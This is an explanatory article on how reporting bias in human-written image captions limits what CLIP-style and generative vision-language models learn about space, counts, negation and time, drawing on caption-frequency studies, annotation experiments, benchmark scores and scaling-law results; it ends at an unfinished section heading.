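# Reporting bias in image captions and what language supervision fails to teach vision models

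## How captions train a vision model, and what people leave out of them

Many computer vision models learn from images paired with text that people wrote for other people, such as the alt text of an image on a web page or a paid annotator's description of a photograph. This method, called caption supervision, replaces an older one in which annotators sorted training images into a fixed list of categories. A model can learn far more concepts from captions than from a fixed list because the web holds billions of captioned images and a caption can contain any word.

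Caption writers leave things out. Someone captioning a photo of bananas doesn't mention their colour, assuming the reader knows it, and probably doesn't count them either. Reporting bias is the gap between how often something is true or visible and how often people mention it. The gap matters for a vision model that learns from captions. The model learns to link words reliably to images for some concepts but not others, depending partly on the training method and partly on the habits of the people who write captions.

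### How CLIP learns

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The paper describes an earlier system, from 2016, that learned image features by predicting which words occur in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photos. CLIP instead learns to match images with their text, and Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web.

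CLIP consists of two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and a text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each picture gets exactly one vector, however crowded the scene, and so does each text. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, then compares an image with a text by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This sum is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

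Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. Write sᵢⱼ for the similarity between image i and text j, so that sᵢᵢ belongs to a true pair. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The fraction in the second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text i. The loss is symmetric because it covers both matching images to texts and matching texts to images. The model learns the temperature τ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07. A lower τ gives small differences in similarity more effect.

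The similarities below are invented examples of what the encoders might produce for a batch of three pairs. A temperature of 0.1 keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | "bananas in a bowl" | "a dog on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the bananas | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bus | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Dividing the top row by 0.1 gives 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80, so the probability of the right caption for the banana photo is 20.09/23.80 = 0.84. The loss for that photo is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.170. The same steps give 0.095 for the dog photo and 0.349 for the bus photo, which is fairly similar to the dog caption. The average over the three images is 0.205. The columns compare each text with the three images, and here the loss happens to be 0.170 for every text. The loss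 for the batch is the mean of the two directions, (0.205 + 0.170)/2 ≈ 0.187. Random guessing among three options would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10. A training step then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities on the diagonal and lower the others. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

This calculation doesn't require the word "yellow", because the model only has to distinguish the banana photo from a dog and a bus. It may well use the colour as a clue to the word "bananas", but this pair does nothing to connect the colour with its name. The pair can even weaken that connection. If another caption in the batch reads "yellow scooter", training treats the banana photo as a mismatch for that caption and pushes the two apart, even though the bananas are just as yellow.

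A random batch will also seldom contain two captions that differ only in a detail, but researchers can add a hard negative, which is a wrong caption or image that differs from the right one in a single respect, such as two swapped words. If "a sofa on a dog" is added to the batch above and gets the same similarity to the dog photo as the true caption, 0.4, the probability of the true caption falls from 0.91 to 0.48, and the loss for that photo rises from 0.095 to 0.742. To lower the loss, the encoders have to represent which object is on top of the other. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, cite several groups who think the ordinary contrastive task is too easy and propose hard negatives as the cure, but they themselves suspect that the problem is the captions.

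### Models that write text

CLIP can only score how well an image and a text match, whereas a generative vision-language model takes an image and a text, such as a question, and writes an answer. Usually an image encoder produces a sequence of vectors, one for each small patch of the picture, a connecting layer converts them into a form that a language model can read, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The training loss is the sum of −log P(next token | earlier tokens, image) over the training text. Many of these models take their image encoder from CLIP or a related model. Gemma and Qwen, for instance, use the vision encoders of SigLIP 2, according to *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026). The original SigLIP changed CLIP's training method to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not, instead of comparing pairs across the whole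 batch.

This dependence on CLIP may be weakening. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point to Kimi K3, whose developers trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model, and to models that have no separate encoder. In their controlled comparison, using the same total compute, an encoder that started from scratch did as well on visual questions as encoders with separate pretraining. Their multimodal models still learned from captions, though, which another model had rewritten, a practice known as recaptioning.

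An image encoder can capture a property even when no word picks out the images that have it. Researchers usually test whether an encoder captures a property with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, collect its embeddings for images with and without the property, and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and outputs yes if the sum passes a threshold. If a probe can tell yellow objects from others, the embeddings contain information about colour. The concept is anchored only if the text "yellow" also picks out the same images, so that the text side and the image side agree.

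In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) joined 70 vision encoders to three small language models. Linear probing predicted the ranking of the combined models only moderately well, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.59. Rank correlations were higher, between 0.82 and 0.90, for a measure of whether images that the encoder represents as similar have captions that the language model also represents as similar.

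### Where captions come from

OpenAI never released the image-text pairs used to train CLIP. Most of what outsiders know about web-scale captions comes from LAION-5B, a public dataset that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built so that people outside large companies could train models like CLIP. Its captions are alt text, which is written into a web page's code and displayed when an image cannot load. Screen readers also read alt text aloud to blind and partially sighted people, and search engines use it to index the page.

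Schuhmann and colleagues collected images with alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They dropped texts of under five characters and very small image files. They then scored the remaining pairs with an existing CLIP model and discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images, leaving 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports an estimated 700 million duplicates in the set. The dataset has since been re-released with about 5.5 billion pairs, after links to suspected child abuse material were found in it.

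The sample captions that Schuhmann and colleagues print are not thorough, even though such text is meant for people who cannot see the image. A search for a dog rolling in the snow at sunset returns a picture captioned "sun snow dog", and a search for an armchair that looks like an apple returns "Green Apple Chair". Filtering captions by their similarity to the image can remove unrelated text, but it cannot add details the writer left out.

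The other main source is paid annotation. COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday scenes, has far fewer captions, but they are much more careful. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and collected just over a million captions, usually five per image, each from a different person. Workers were told to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. Some information is missing from COCO because they were also told "Do not describe unimportant details", and not to write about what might have happened before or after the picture.

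### Reporting bias

The idea of reporting bias comes from work on text without pictures. Around 2010, several research groups were building programs to gather general knowledge from the web, assuming that claims made often are usually true. Gordon and Van Durme questioned this in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They defined reporting bias as the potential discrepancy between reality and its description in text, and showed it with word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurs 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. The text mentions someone's eyes 18,455,030 times and someone's spleen 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1, though nearly everyone has both.

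For most such pairs nobody has a real-world count to set against the text. Vehicle crashes are an exception. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, while the web text mentions motorcycle crashes 269,158 times and plane crashes 603,933 times. That is under three mentions per motorcycle crash and about 7,300 per plane crash. (The division is crude, since the text is not limited to American crashes of that year.)

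The counts depend on the method. Knext, one of the programs that extract general claims, extracted 41,215 claims that a person may breathe and 16,890 that a person may murder, which reverses the order of the raw word counts. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the reversal partly to the program's filters, which discard any claim about murder that lacks a victim. A better method could therefore correct some of the distortion in the raw counts.

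Gordon and Van Durme offer hypotheses, but no measured theory, about why people leave some facts out. The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence, so they mention "a blue pencil" but not "a yellow pencil". But people do report unsurprising things they care about, such as the homes lost in a forest fire, and they leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. What people leave out also varies with the genre, so a sports page and an encyclopedia will have different gaps. Some knowledge is hardly ever stated because everyone has it before they can read, for example that a solid object keeps its shape or that "above" and "below" exclude each other.

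Unstated knowledge can still leave traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" would be an odd remark if trees did not normally have them. A system that looks for such constructions can learn from them. CLIP's loss has no step that does this. It matches a caption to a picture and does not use what the caption implies about other pictures.

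### Grice's maxims in a caption

The philosopher Paul Grice had described the underlying habit in 1975. People who talk to each other cooperate, he argued, and they follow tacit rules that listeners rely on. He grouped the rules under four maxims, and Kamath and colleagues apply them to captions:

- Quantity: say as much as the purpose needs and no more. Someone who sees six cats will tend to write "a group of cats", since the exact number costs effort and few readers want it.
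- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for. Under a photo of a boy throwing a ball, a writer will not add that the ball fell afterwards, because the photo doesn't show it.
- Relation: be relevant. If the picture is there to announce a newly adopted cat, the caption is about the cat, and the dog next to it may go unmentioned.
- Manner: be clear. "A cat left of a dog" leaves open whether the left is the viewer's or the dog's, and "a cat and a dog" avoids the problem.

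Grice's maxims overlap. Kamath and colleagues explain the missing "left of" by quantity and quality as well as by manner, and with that much freedom one could probably explain nearly any omission after the fact. Researchers can use the maxims to decide where to look for gaps, but they have to count to find out how large a gap is. Annotators are also an odd case for the theory, since they don't know who will read the caption or what it is for, and have only general habits to go on.

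*Inverting Grice’s Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) gives firmer evidence that omission follows a pattern. It formalizes the maxim of quantity: if a reader who knows fact F can infer fact G, a writer who mentions F will tend not to mention G. For example, a writer who reports that Denver won does not add that the other team lost. In reports of 55 American football games, 98.2% named the winner or the loser but not both. If writers had dropped facts at random, the figure would have been 47.9%. Sorower and colleagues also used this model of omission to learn from incomplete reports which facts imply others. From artificial reports that mentioned only about 42% of the facts, their program learned rules that recovered 85% of them. However, those rules were very simple ("if one team wins, the other loses"), and the model of omission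 was built into the program.

### Visible, and worth saying

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, built such a model for pictures. For a given word, let y = 1 if people mention the concept in their captions and y = 0 if not. Let z = 1 if the concept is visible in image I. Captions reveal y, and z stays hidden. The model splits the chance of a mention in two:

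P(y = 1 | I) = P(y = 1 | z = 1, I) · P(z = 1 | I) + P(y = 1 | z = 0, I) · P(z = 0 | I)

P(z = 1 | I) is the chance that the concept is visible. P(y = 1 | z = 1, I) is its relevance, the chance that people find it worth mentioning when it is visible. The last product covers mentions of things not in the picture and is normally tiny.

Suppose yellow is visible in a photo of ripe bananas with probability 0.98. *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* (Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes, 2015) provides a realistic figure for relevance. In its experiment, Dutch speakers named the colour of typically coloured objects 14.3% of the time, and of atypically coloured ones 75.3%. With 0.14 for relevance and 0.01 for a false mention, the chance that people write "yellow" for the bananas is 0.14 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.14. For a yellow tomato whose colour is just as visible, it is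 0.75 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.74. A classifier that learns directly from captions will tend towards these two numbers, because they match how often people write the word. It will therefore give "yellow" about five times as high a probability for the tomato as for the bananas.

The 0.14 could equally be the product of low visibility and high relevance, and a single caption isn't enough to tell which. To address this, Misra and colleagues have both parts share one network across a thousand words. They also start training as if the captions were complete and let the relevance part change later. They tested the model on 73 object categories for which COCO has full labels, using mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how well a classifier ranks images. A standard classifier trained on captions scored 63.7, the visibility part of the new model scored 66.8, and a model with access to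 the true labels scored 76.3. The new model therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on true labels. Most of the benefit depended on letting relevance vary with the image, which fits the view that omission depends on the scene rather than being random. CLIP's loss has no relevance term.

Misra and colleagues compared COCO's captions with its object labels and found that the most under-reported category was mentioned about half as often as it appeared. For many categories, the objects left out were mostly small or medium-sized. *MM-GEN* (Joshi, Nushi and colleagues, 2025) reports more omission in the same dataset, with a quarter of the object categories mentioned in the captions of only about 25% of the images that contain them.

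The two results look inconsistent, most likely because they count mentions differently. Misra and colleagues treat an object as mentioned if any of an image's five captions names it, while Joshi and colleagues plot a percentage of captions. If each writer independently had a 25% chance of naming an object, at least one of the five would name it for 1 − 0.75⁵ = 76% of images. The true figure should be lower because real writers' choices are not independent, and all five may ignore the same cup in the background. The single-caption rate is more relevant to a model that sees one caption at a time.

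### Omission, false captions and rarity

Captions can fail a model in other ways. A false caption attaches a word to a picture that does not show the thing, and this is common in web text. Schuhmann and colleagues note that the text with Flickr images sometimes has little or no connection to their content. Similarity filters exist to catch such cases. Captions can also lack a word because its subject is rare in photographs, which is the main reason they seldom contain "pangolin". Joshi and colleagues distinguish their finding from rarity because the objects are in the pictures and missing only from the text.

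Chen and colleagues use two quantities to distinguish rarity from omission precisely. Let q be the chance that a concept is in an image, and p the chance that a writer uses the word for it when it is present. Among N captions, the word appears about N·q·p times. A rare concept has a low q, and a concept that writers often omit has a low p. The formula assumes that nobody uses a word for something absent, so it fails for false captions.

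Suppose two words each occur in one caption per thousand. One names an animal that appears in one picture per thousand and that everybody mentions (q = 0.001, p = 1). The other describes something visible in half of all pictures, which people mention once in 500 times (q = 0.5, p = 0.002). The words are equally common in captions, but they affect training differently. Every picture of the animal comes with its name. For each picture captioned with the other word, 499 show the same thing but have captions without the word. If one of those 499 is in the same batch as a caption that uses the word, the contrastive loss treats that picture and caption as a mismatch. Collecting more data of the same kind raises N but not p, so more captions contain the word, but the ratio stays at 499 to 1. Kamath and colleagues expect little from scale alone because the habits that produce the omissions do not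 change as the dataset grows.

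## What four training corpora say about their images

If caption writers follow Grice's maxims, some kinds of language should be rare in captions, however many captions there are. Kamath and colleagues picked out four: spatial relations, counts, negation, and the order of events in time. They argue that the captions used to train vision models do lack such language, that models trained on them do badly at the corresponding skills, and that neither more captions nor larger models will fix this.

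The maxims already account for missing counts and a missing "left of", and they account for missing negation in a similar way. A photo of a dog and a cat contains no parrots or tractors, but anyone who mentions that one of them is absent implies that it matters. Negative sentences are also harder for people to process than positive ones. For spatial language, Kamath and colleagues draw on the linguist Leonard Talmy's idea that people tend to locate a small, movable object by a larger one. They write "a poster above a bed" and hardly ever "a bed under a poster". A cat and a dog are about equally large and movable, so neither is a natural landmark and the writer will probably just name both.

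Linguists use the term "question under discussion" for the question, stated or implied, that a text answers. People captioning a photo seldom have "How many are there?" or "What happened next?" in mind. This version of the theory is easier to test than the maxims because it implies that writers will supply the missing words when asked.

### Searching the captions

Kamath and colleagues searched four bodies of text. The first is LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B and the training set of the OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP. The second is COCO, which has careful captions by paid annotators. The other two are the complete training texts of the generative models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. LLaVA-1.5's text was largely written by the language model GPT-4. Molmo's comes from PixMo, a set of long descriptions that annotators spoke aloud, and from several question-answering datasets.

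The researchers searched the captions for "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for spatial relations; the numbers from two to ten, as words or digits, for counting; "not" and "n't" for negation; and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "under" in "Kitchen ideas under 5000" and "after" in "After Shave Lotion". The researchers therefore read 100 hits for each skill in each corpus and scaled down the raw figure to match the share in which the image showed what the word described. In LAION, for example, 8.8% of captions contain a number from the list, but the final estimate is 1.7%, which implies that about 19 of the 100 hits were genuine.

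The table gives the estimated percentage of texts that truly express each skill, with the raw percentage of keyword hits in brackets.

| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | 0.1 (0.3) | 1.7 (8.8) | 0.1 (0.8) | 0.2 (0.9) |
| COCO | 3.7 (3.7) | 10.4 (10.8) | 0.1 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 (5.8) | 6.0 (12.4) | 1.4 (5.2) | 0.6 (1.7) |
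| Molmo training data | 2.2 (3.3) | 16.8 (28.8) | 3.2 (6.0) | 0.3 (2.9) |

The word "white" occurs in 3% of LAION captions and "black" in 3.2%, which makes "black" some 30 times as common as all the genuine spatial phrases together. This comparison is a little unfair because nobody checked the hits for "black" by hand. The ratio of raw hits is about ten. Numbers are also more common than "black". Kamath and colleagues give a better argument for why colours are easier to learn. Black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so each example helps with the next, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike.

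The samples are small. Molmo's temporal figure fell from 2.9% to 0.3%, which implies about ten genuine hits in a hundred, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.16% to 0.5%. Temporal language is rare even at the top of that range, but some of the differences between rows, such as 0.1% against 0.2%, may be due to chance.

The keyword lists probably matter more than the sampling. The search for negation misses "no" and "without", and the search for spatial language misses "behind" and "above". The researchers also dropped "on" because it mostly appeared in phrases such as "on sale", even though it is one of the four relations in their spatial test. In COCO, where "a dog on a sofa" would be an ordinary caption, leaving out "on" may miss many real examples. A low percentage of LAION is still a large number of captions, since one in a thousand is about 2.3 million.

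These figures alone can't establish reporting bias, because a word count doesn't distinguish what writers leave out from what images rarely show. Exact counts above two might be rare in captions because people don't bother to count, or because few photos contain several of the same object. Kamath and colleagues noticed the second effect in a sample of COCO images. Measuring how much people leave out requires keeping the images the same and changing something about the writers.

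### The same hundred pictures under four sets of instructions

In their controlled study, Kamath and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to caption 100 random COCO images, once under each of four sets of instructions. Three sets used the wording from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, with light formatting changes. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. Captions had to have at least eight words and had no maximum length. The researchers paid $15 per hour of estimated work and gave a bonus to those who took longer, but they did not announce the bonus beforehand, so writers had the usual reason to be brief.

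The researchers then counted by hand how many of the 100 captions truly expressed each skill:

| | COCO's wording | LLaVA-1.5's wording | PixMo's wording | Written for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |

For the same pictures, the number of captions with negation rose from 2 to 52, and the number with temporal language rose from 2 to 44. Ordinary participants produced such language when asked, so neither the contents of the images nor the difficulty of putting it into words can explain why it was so rare under COCO's wording. This is much better evidence for reporting bias than the frequencies are, because the experiment changes only the chance that a person mentions something.

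The large differences are far too big to be due to chance, even with 100 captions per condition, but the small ones could be. Spatial language is not clearly more common under the purpose-written instructions (14) than under COCO's (8). It may be less common than under PixMo's (21), perhaps because writers who had to cover four things paid less attention to each.

COCO's instructions forbid describing the moments before and after the picture, which could explain the missing temporal language there. But people who followed LLaVA's and PixMo's instructions, which don't ask about time, used no more of it. Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking for one kind of information doesn't elicit the others. Their results mostly support this, except that PixMo's instructions, which ask for the objects, their counts and their positions, produced negation in 12 captions without requesting it.

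People will write almost anything if they are paid to, including sentences about absent parrots. This fits the theory that they normally leave such things out because they are useless to a reader. The study does not show whether a model would learn from captions written this way. It also covers only COCO's everyday scenes, so the size of the effect could be quite different for the product photos and logos on the web.

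Longer captions don't solve the problem by themselves. When participants followed COCO's instructions for 50 of the images but had to write at least 50 words, ten captions contained spatial language and 25 contained counts, about double the earlier rates. None contained negation or temporal language, though with only 50 captions, the true rate of either could be as high as about 6%. People who have to write more seem to add more of the same kinds of information.

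Captions written by a language model have a different problem. GPT-4's instructions for the LLaVA data included "object counts" and "relative positions between objects", and the resulting training set has more keyword hits for both than COCO has. But only about half of the hits for numbers in LLaVA's data were genuine, compared with about 96% in COCO. Kamath and colleagues found that many of the others were errors, such as a "left of" that should have been "right of". Genuine counts therefore appear in 6.0% of LLaVA's texts, compared with 10.4% of COCO's. Negation and temporal language, which were not in the instructions, stayed rare. Language models seem to pick up the omissions in the human writing they learn from, and a model that is also bad at counting will add false captions. Anyone who replaces web captions with machine-written ones on a large scale has to deal with both the omissions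 and the errors.

### Whether the models fail where the captions are silent

A model may still learn something that most of its training captions omit, either from the few examples that include it or from text that a keyword search misses. Kamath and colleagues therefore adapted four existing tests in which a model must identify the right description of an image.

- The spatial test has 412 photos of two household objects, with four captions that differ only in "on", "under", "left of" or "right of".
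- In the counting test, 507 images show between two and ten objects of one kind, and the model has to choose the number.
- For negation there are 800 cropped photos of single objects. Three of the four captions deny something true of the object, for example that a brown bear is furry, and one correctly denies something false, such as that it is flying.
- The temporal test has 200 items, each with two captions such as "a dog before catching a frisbee" and "a dog after catching a frisbee".

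CLIP models choose the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Generative models read all the options in a prompt and name one, except in the counting test, where they answer with a number. In an earlier draft from 2025, Kamath and colleagues warned that the two kinds of score are not comparable, because only the generative models see all the options at once. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

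| | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (smallest) | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 12.3 | 52.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6 | 47.3 | 33.4 | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
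| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| People (estimate) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The OpenCLIP models score near chance on spatial and temporal questions. They score far below chance on negation because they ignore the "not" and pick a caption whose attribute matches the picture. Counting is the only one of the four skills they have to some degree, and counts are also the most common of the four in LAION, which is the pattern the theory predicts.

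The correlation covers only four skills, though, and three of them are close together at the low end. The trend therefore depends on counting alone, and the counting images originally came from LAION, so the models may have seen them in training. Kamath and colleagues shortened the captions to forms like "3 light bulbs" to make memorised text less useful, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

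Molmo does not fit this pattern. Negation occurs in 3.2% of its training text, spatial language in 2.2% and temporal language in 0.3%. Rescaling each score as (score − chance)/(100 − chance) corrects for the different chance levels, with 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. On this scale, Molmo 7B-D scores 83% on spatial questions, 61% on temporal ones and 22% on negation, even though negation is about ten times as common in its training text as temporal language.

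Comparisons between models have the same problem. LLaVA's training text has about twice the spatial language of Molmo's, yet both LLaVA models score well below Molmo 7B-D on the spatial test. One likely reason is that part of PixMo gives object positions as coordinates, which a word search doesn't count. Kamath and colleagues wrote in their 2025 draft that frequency "predicts" performance. In the 2026 version they describe a correspondence, a weaker claim that fits the data better.

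They also observe that when a caption contains a spatial or temporal phrase, the phrase tends to come after the words for the most noticeable things in the picture. The nouns are usually enough to find the right image in the batch, so the model can ignore the rest of the caption. If it does, it learns nothing about space from many of LAION's 2.3 million spatial captions.

### Before and after

Temporal language is unusual in this group because a photo shows only one moment. To choose between "before catching a frisbee" and "after catching a frisbee", a model has to link the catch to a visible change, here whether the frisbee is in the dog's mouth, and detect it in the photo. On 200 two-way questions, random guessing will usually score between 43% and 57%. Three of the five OpenCLIP models trained on LAION score in that range, and the other two are barely above it, at 58.5% and 59%.

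The generative models score between 67.5% and 97%, although temporal language is almost as rare in the image-text data of LLaVA and Molmo as it is in LAION. This is probably because their language models were trained on a great deal of ordinary text about what happens before and after things, while CLIP's text encoder was trained only on captions. That would also explain why Molmo does much better on temporal questions than the frequency of "before" and "after" in its training data would suggest.

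In *Chronological Blindness*, Goswami and Deep (2026) asked eight open models to put images of a process in order, place a single image within a process, or estimate how much time separates two images. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.89 for people. However, the images are simple computer drawings, such as an ellipse that turns from green to brown to represent ripening fruit, and some models scored zero on whole tasks because they didn't answer in the required format. Fine-tuning on only 151 examples raised accuracy on the time estimates from near zero to 0.43. Goswami and Deep take this as a sign that part of the gap comes from trouble following instructions, and the study provides little evidence about captions.

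In video, time-related skills improve with model size. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) includes a task that tests whether models can find when an event occurs in a recording. Scores on this task rose by an average of 7.5 points from the smallest to the largest model in four open model families. The best of the 17 models still scored only 55.71 out of 100 on a measure of how well the predicted time span overlaps the true one. Finding an event in a video is a different skill from telling "before" from "after" in a photo, so this neither confirms nor refutes the flat result for CLIP, but it is a reason to think that scale may help with some time-related skills.

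### More data and larger models

The title *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* rests mainly on 32 OpenCLIP models. They differ in size, in training data (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION) and in the number of pairs they processed during training, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion). Most of this design comes from Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, who described the relation between a model's error E and its training compute C with a power law:

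E = β · C^α

Both β and α come from fitting the curve to the results, and a more negative α means error falls faster as compute grows. For ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, Cherti and colleagues found α = −0.11. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.11, or about 0.78.

Kamath and colleagues drew the same kind of curve for their own tests. Neither temporal nor spatial error fell with compute, though the curve fitted the spatial results badly. Error on negation fell very slightly and stayed near 87%, worse than the 75% that guessing would give. Counting improved, but so slowly that, according to the curve, models would need several more orders of magnitude of compute to approach human performance. They found equivalent trends for model size and data size separately.

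The comparison with people makes the outlook seem worse than it needs to. Under a power law, error never reaches zero, so a model would need infinite compute to match a human score of 100% on any test. Even on ImageNet, halving the error takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 545, times the compute. Unlike the ImageNet curve, the spatial and temporal curves don't fall at all within the tested range. Beyond that range the curve is a guess, and Kamath and colleagues say that such laws could fail at much larger scales.

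The results also may not apply to scaling on datasets other than LAION. With the same model architectures, Cherti and colleagues found that OpenAI's original CLIP models, which were trained on a private dataset, improved faster with scale on ImageNet than those trained on LAION (α of −0.16 against −0.11). The LAION models improved faster at finding the right COCO image from its caption (−0.08 against −0.05). They suspect the training data, since differences in batch size didn't explain the gap. This is consistent with the view that caption content matters, but it also means that flat curves for LAION don't rule out steeper ones for another dataset.

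The evidence against scale is weaker for generative models. The larger LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7% on the spatial test and the smaller one scored 37.6%, although both were trained on the same image-text data. The larger model has a bigger language model. On the other three skills, their scores differ by five points or less, and the larger model does worse on negation.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, followed up the question with 26 newer models from the InternVL and Qwen families, whose language models range from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They add a floor to the formula:

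L = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

Here L is the share of wrong answers, N is the size of the language model, and R is the number of vectors that represent the image, which grows with the image's resolution. A, B, α and β are again fitted constants, but this time α and β are positive. e∞ is the error that would remain however large N and R became.

They tracked every question through each of five model series. In 31% of these cases, average accuracy over all sizes and resolutions was below 20%, and extra compute hardly changed the probability of the right answer. The skill a question tested accounted for 37% of the variation in the floor, and the type of scene accounted for 8%. Questions that involved reading text or identifying objects mostly had floors near zero. Questions that required reasoning about aerial and satellite images had the highest floor, 0.78.

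This looks much like the division we would expect from pragmatics, since people do name objects in captions. But Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how often any skill appears in the training text, and they varied model size and image resolution, not the amount of training data. Every model can also fail a question simply because it is hard.

*UniBench* (Al-Tahan, 2024) had already compared 59 models on more than 50 tests and reported that, where scale falls short, better data or a training objective suited to the task offers more promise. Captions that leave things out would produce a flat scaling curve, but so would a loss that lets the model ignore what the captions contain, so the curve alone doesn't identify the cause.

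### Captions from other languages

Kamath and colleagues tested whether English speakers leave out things that speakers of other languages mention. They used a small CLIP model from *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024). Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues had machine-translated the captions of 128 million web images into English and trained the model on the image-caption pairs that matched best. It scored 27.4% on the spatial test, 23.3% on counting, 15.5% on negation and 51.5% on temporal questions. The OpenCLIP model of the same size did better on everything except negation, where it scored 11.5%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages omit these kinds of information.

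One model can't support such a broad claim, and the comparison is unfair because Nguyen and colleagues trained on at most 1.28 billion pairs, including repeats, while the OpenCLIP models processed at least 3 billion. The large drop in counting may well come from the shorter training, since counting is the skill that improved most clearly with scale.

For a better comparison, Nguyen and colleagues also trained models of the same size on the original captions, for the same time and from the same pool of images. Adding the translated captions raised ImageNet accuracy from that baseline's 41.4% to 45.6%. Nobody seems to have run the baseline on the four reasoning tests, though, or counted the spatial and negative phrases in the translations. English and non-English captions do differ in content. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, two samples of English captions scored 0.96, and English against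 non-English captions scored 0.62, after both had passed through the same translation program. It is still unknown whether speakers of some languages write more often about number or position.

### Models that do well on undisclosed data

The best models in the comparison are a problem for the argument, or at least for the paper's title. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all score above 90% on the spatial test and near 90% or higher on counting. Qwen2-VL, with only 7 billion parameters, also scores above 90% on the spatial test. The developers haven't fully disclosed their training data, and the scores fit two explanations. The developers may have collected the data that ordinary captions lack, as Kamath and colleagues suspect, or scale and better language models may have been enough, despite what the OpenCLIP curves suggest.

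Negation is the exception. GPT-4o scores 22.2%, slightly below chance, while o1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scores 64.7%. If the written reasoning explains the difference, some of what looks like a gap in the captions may be a failure to use information the model already has. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what the models of late 2026 can do.

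Researchers might settle the question by training a model from scratch on captions written under the purpose-made instructions and comparing it with one trained on ordinary captions of the same images. Kamath and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to do this. They instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on data with many counting questions, which raised its counting score by less than five points.

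## Word order and attribute binding

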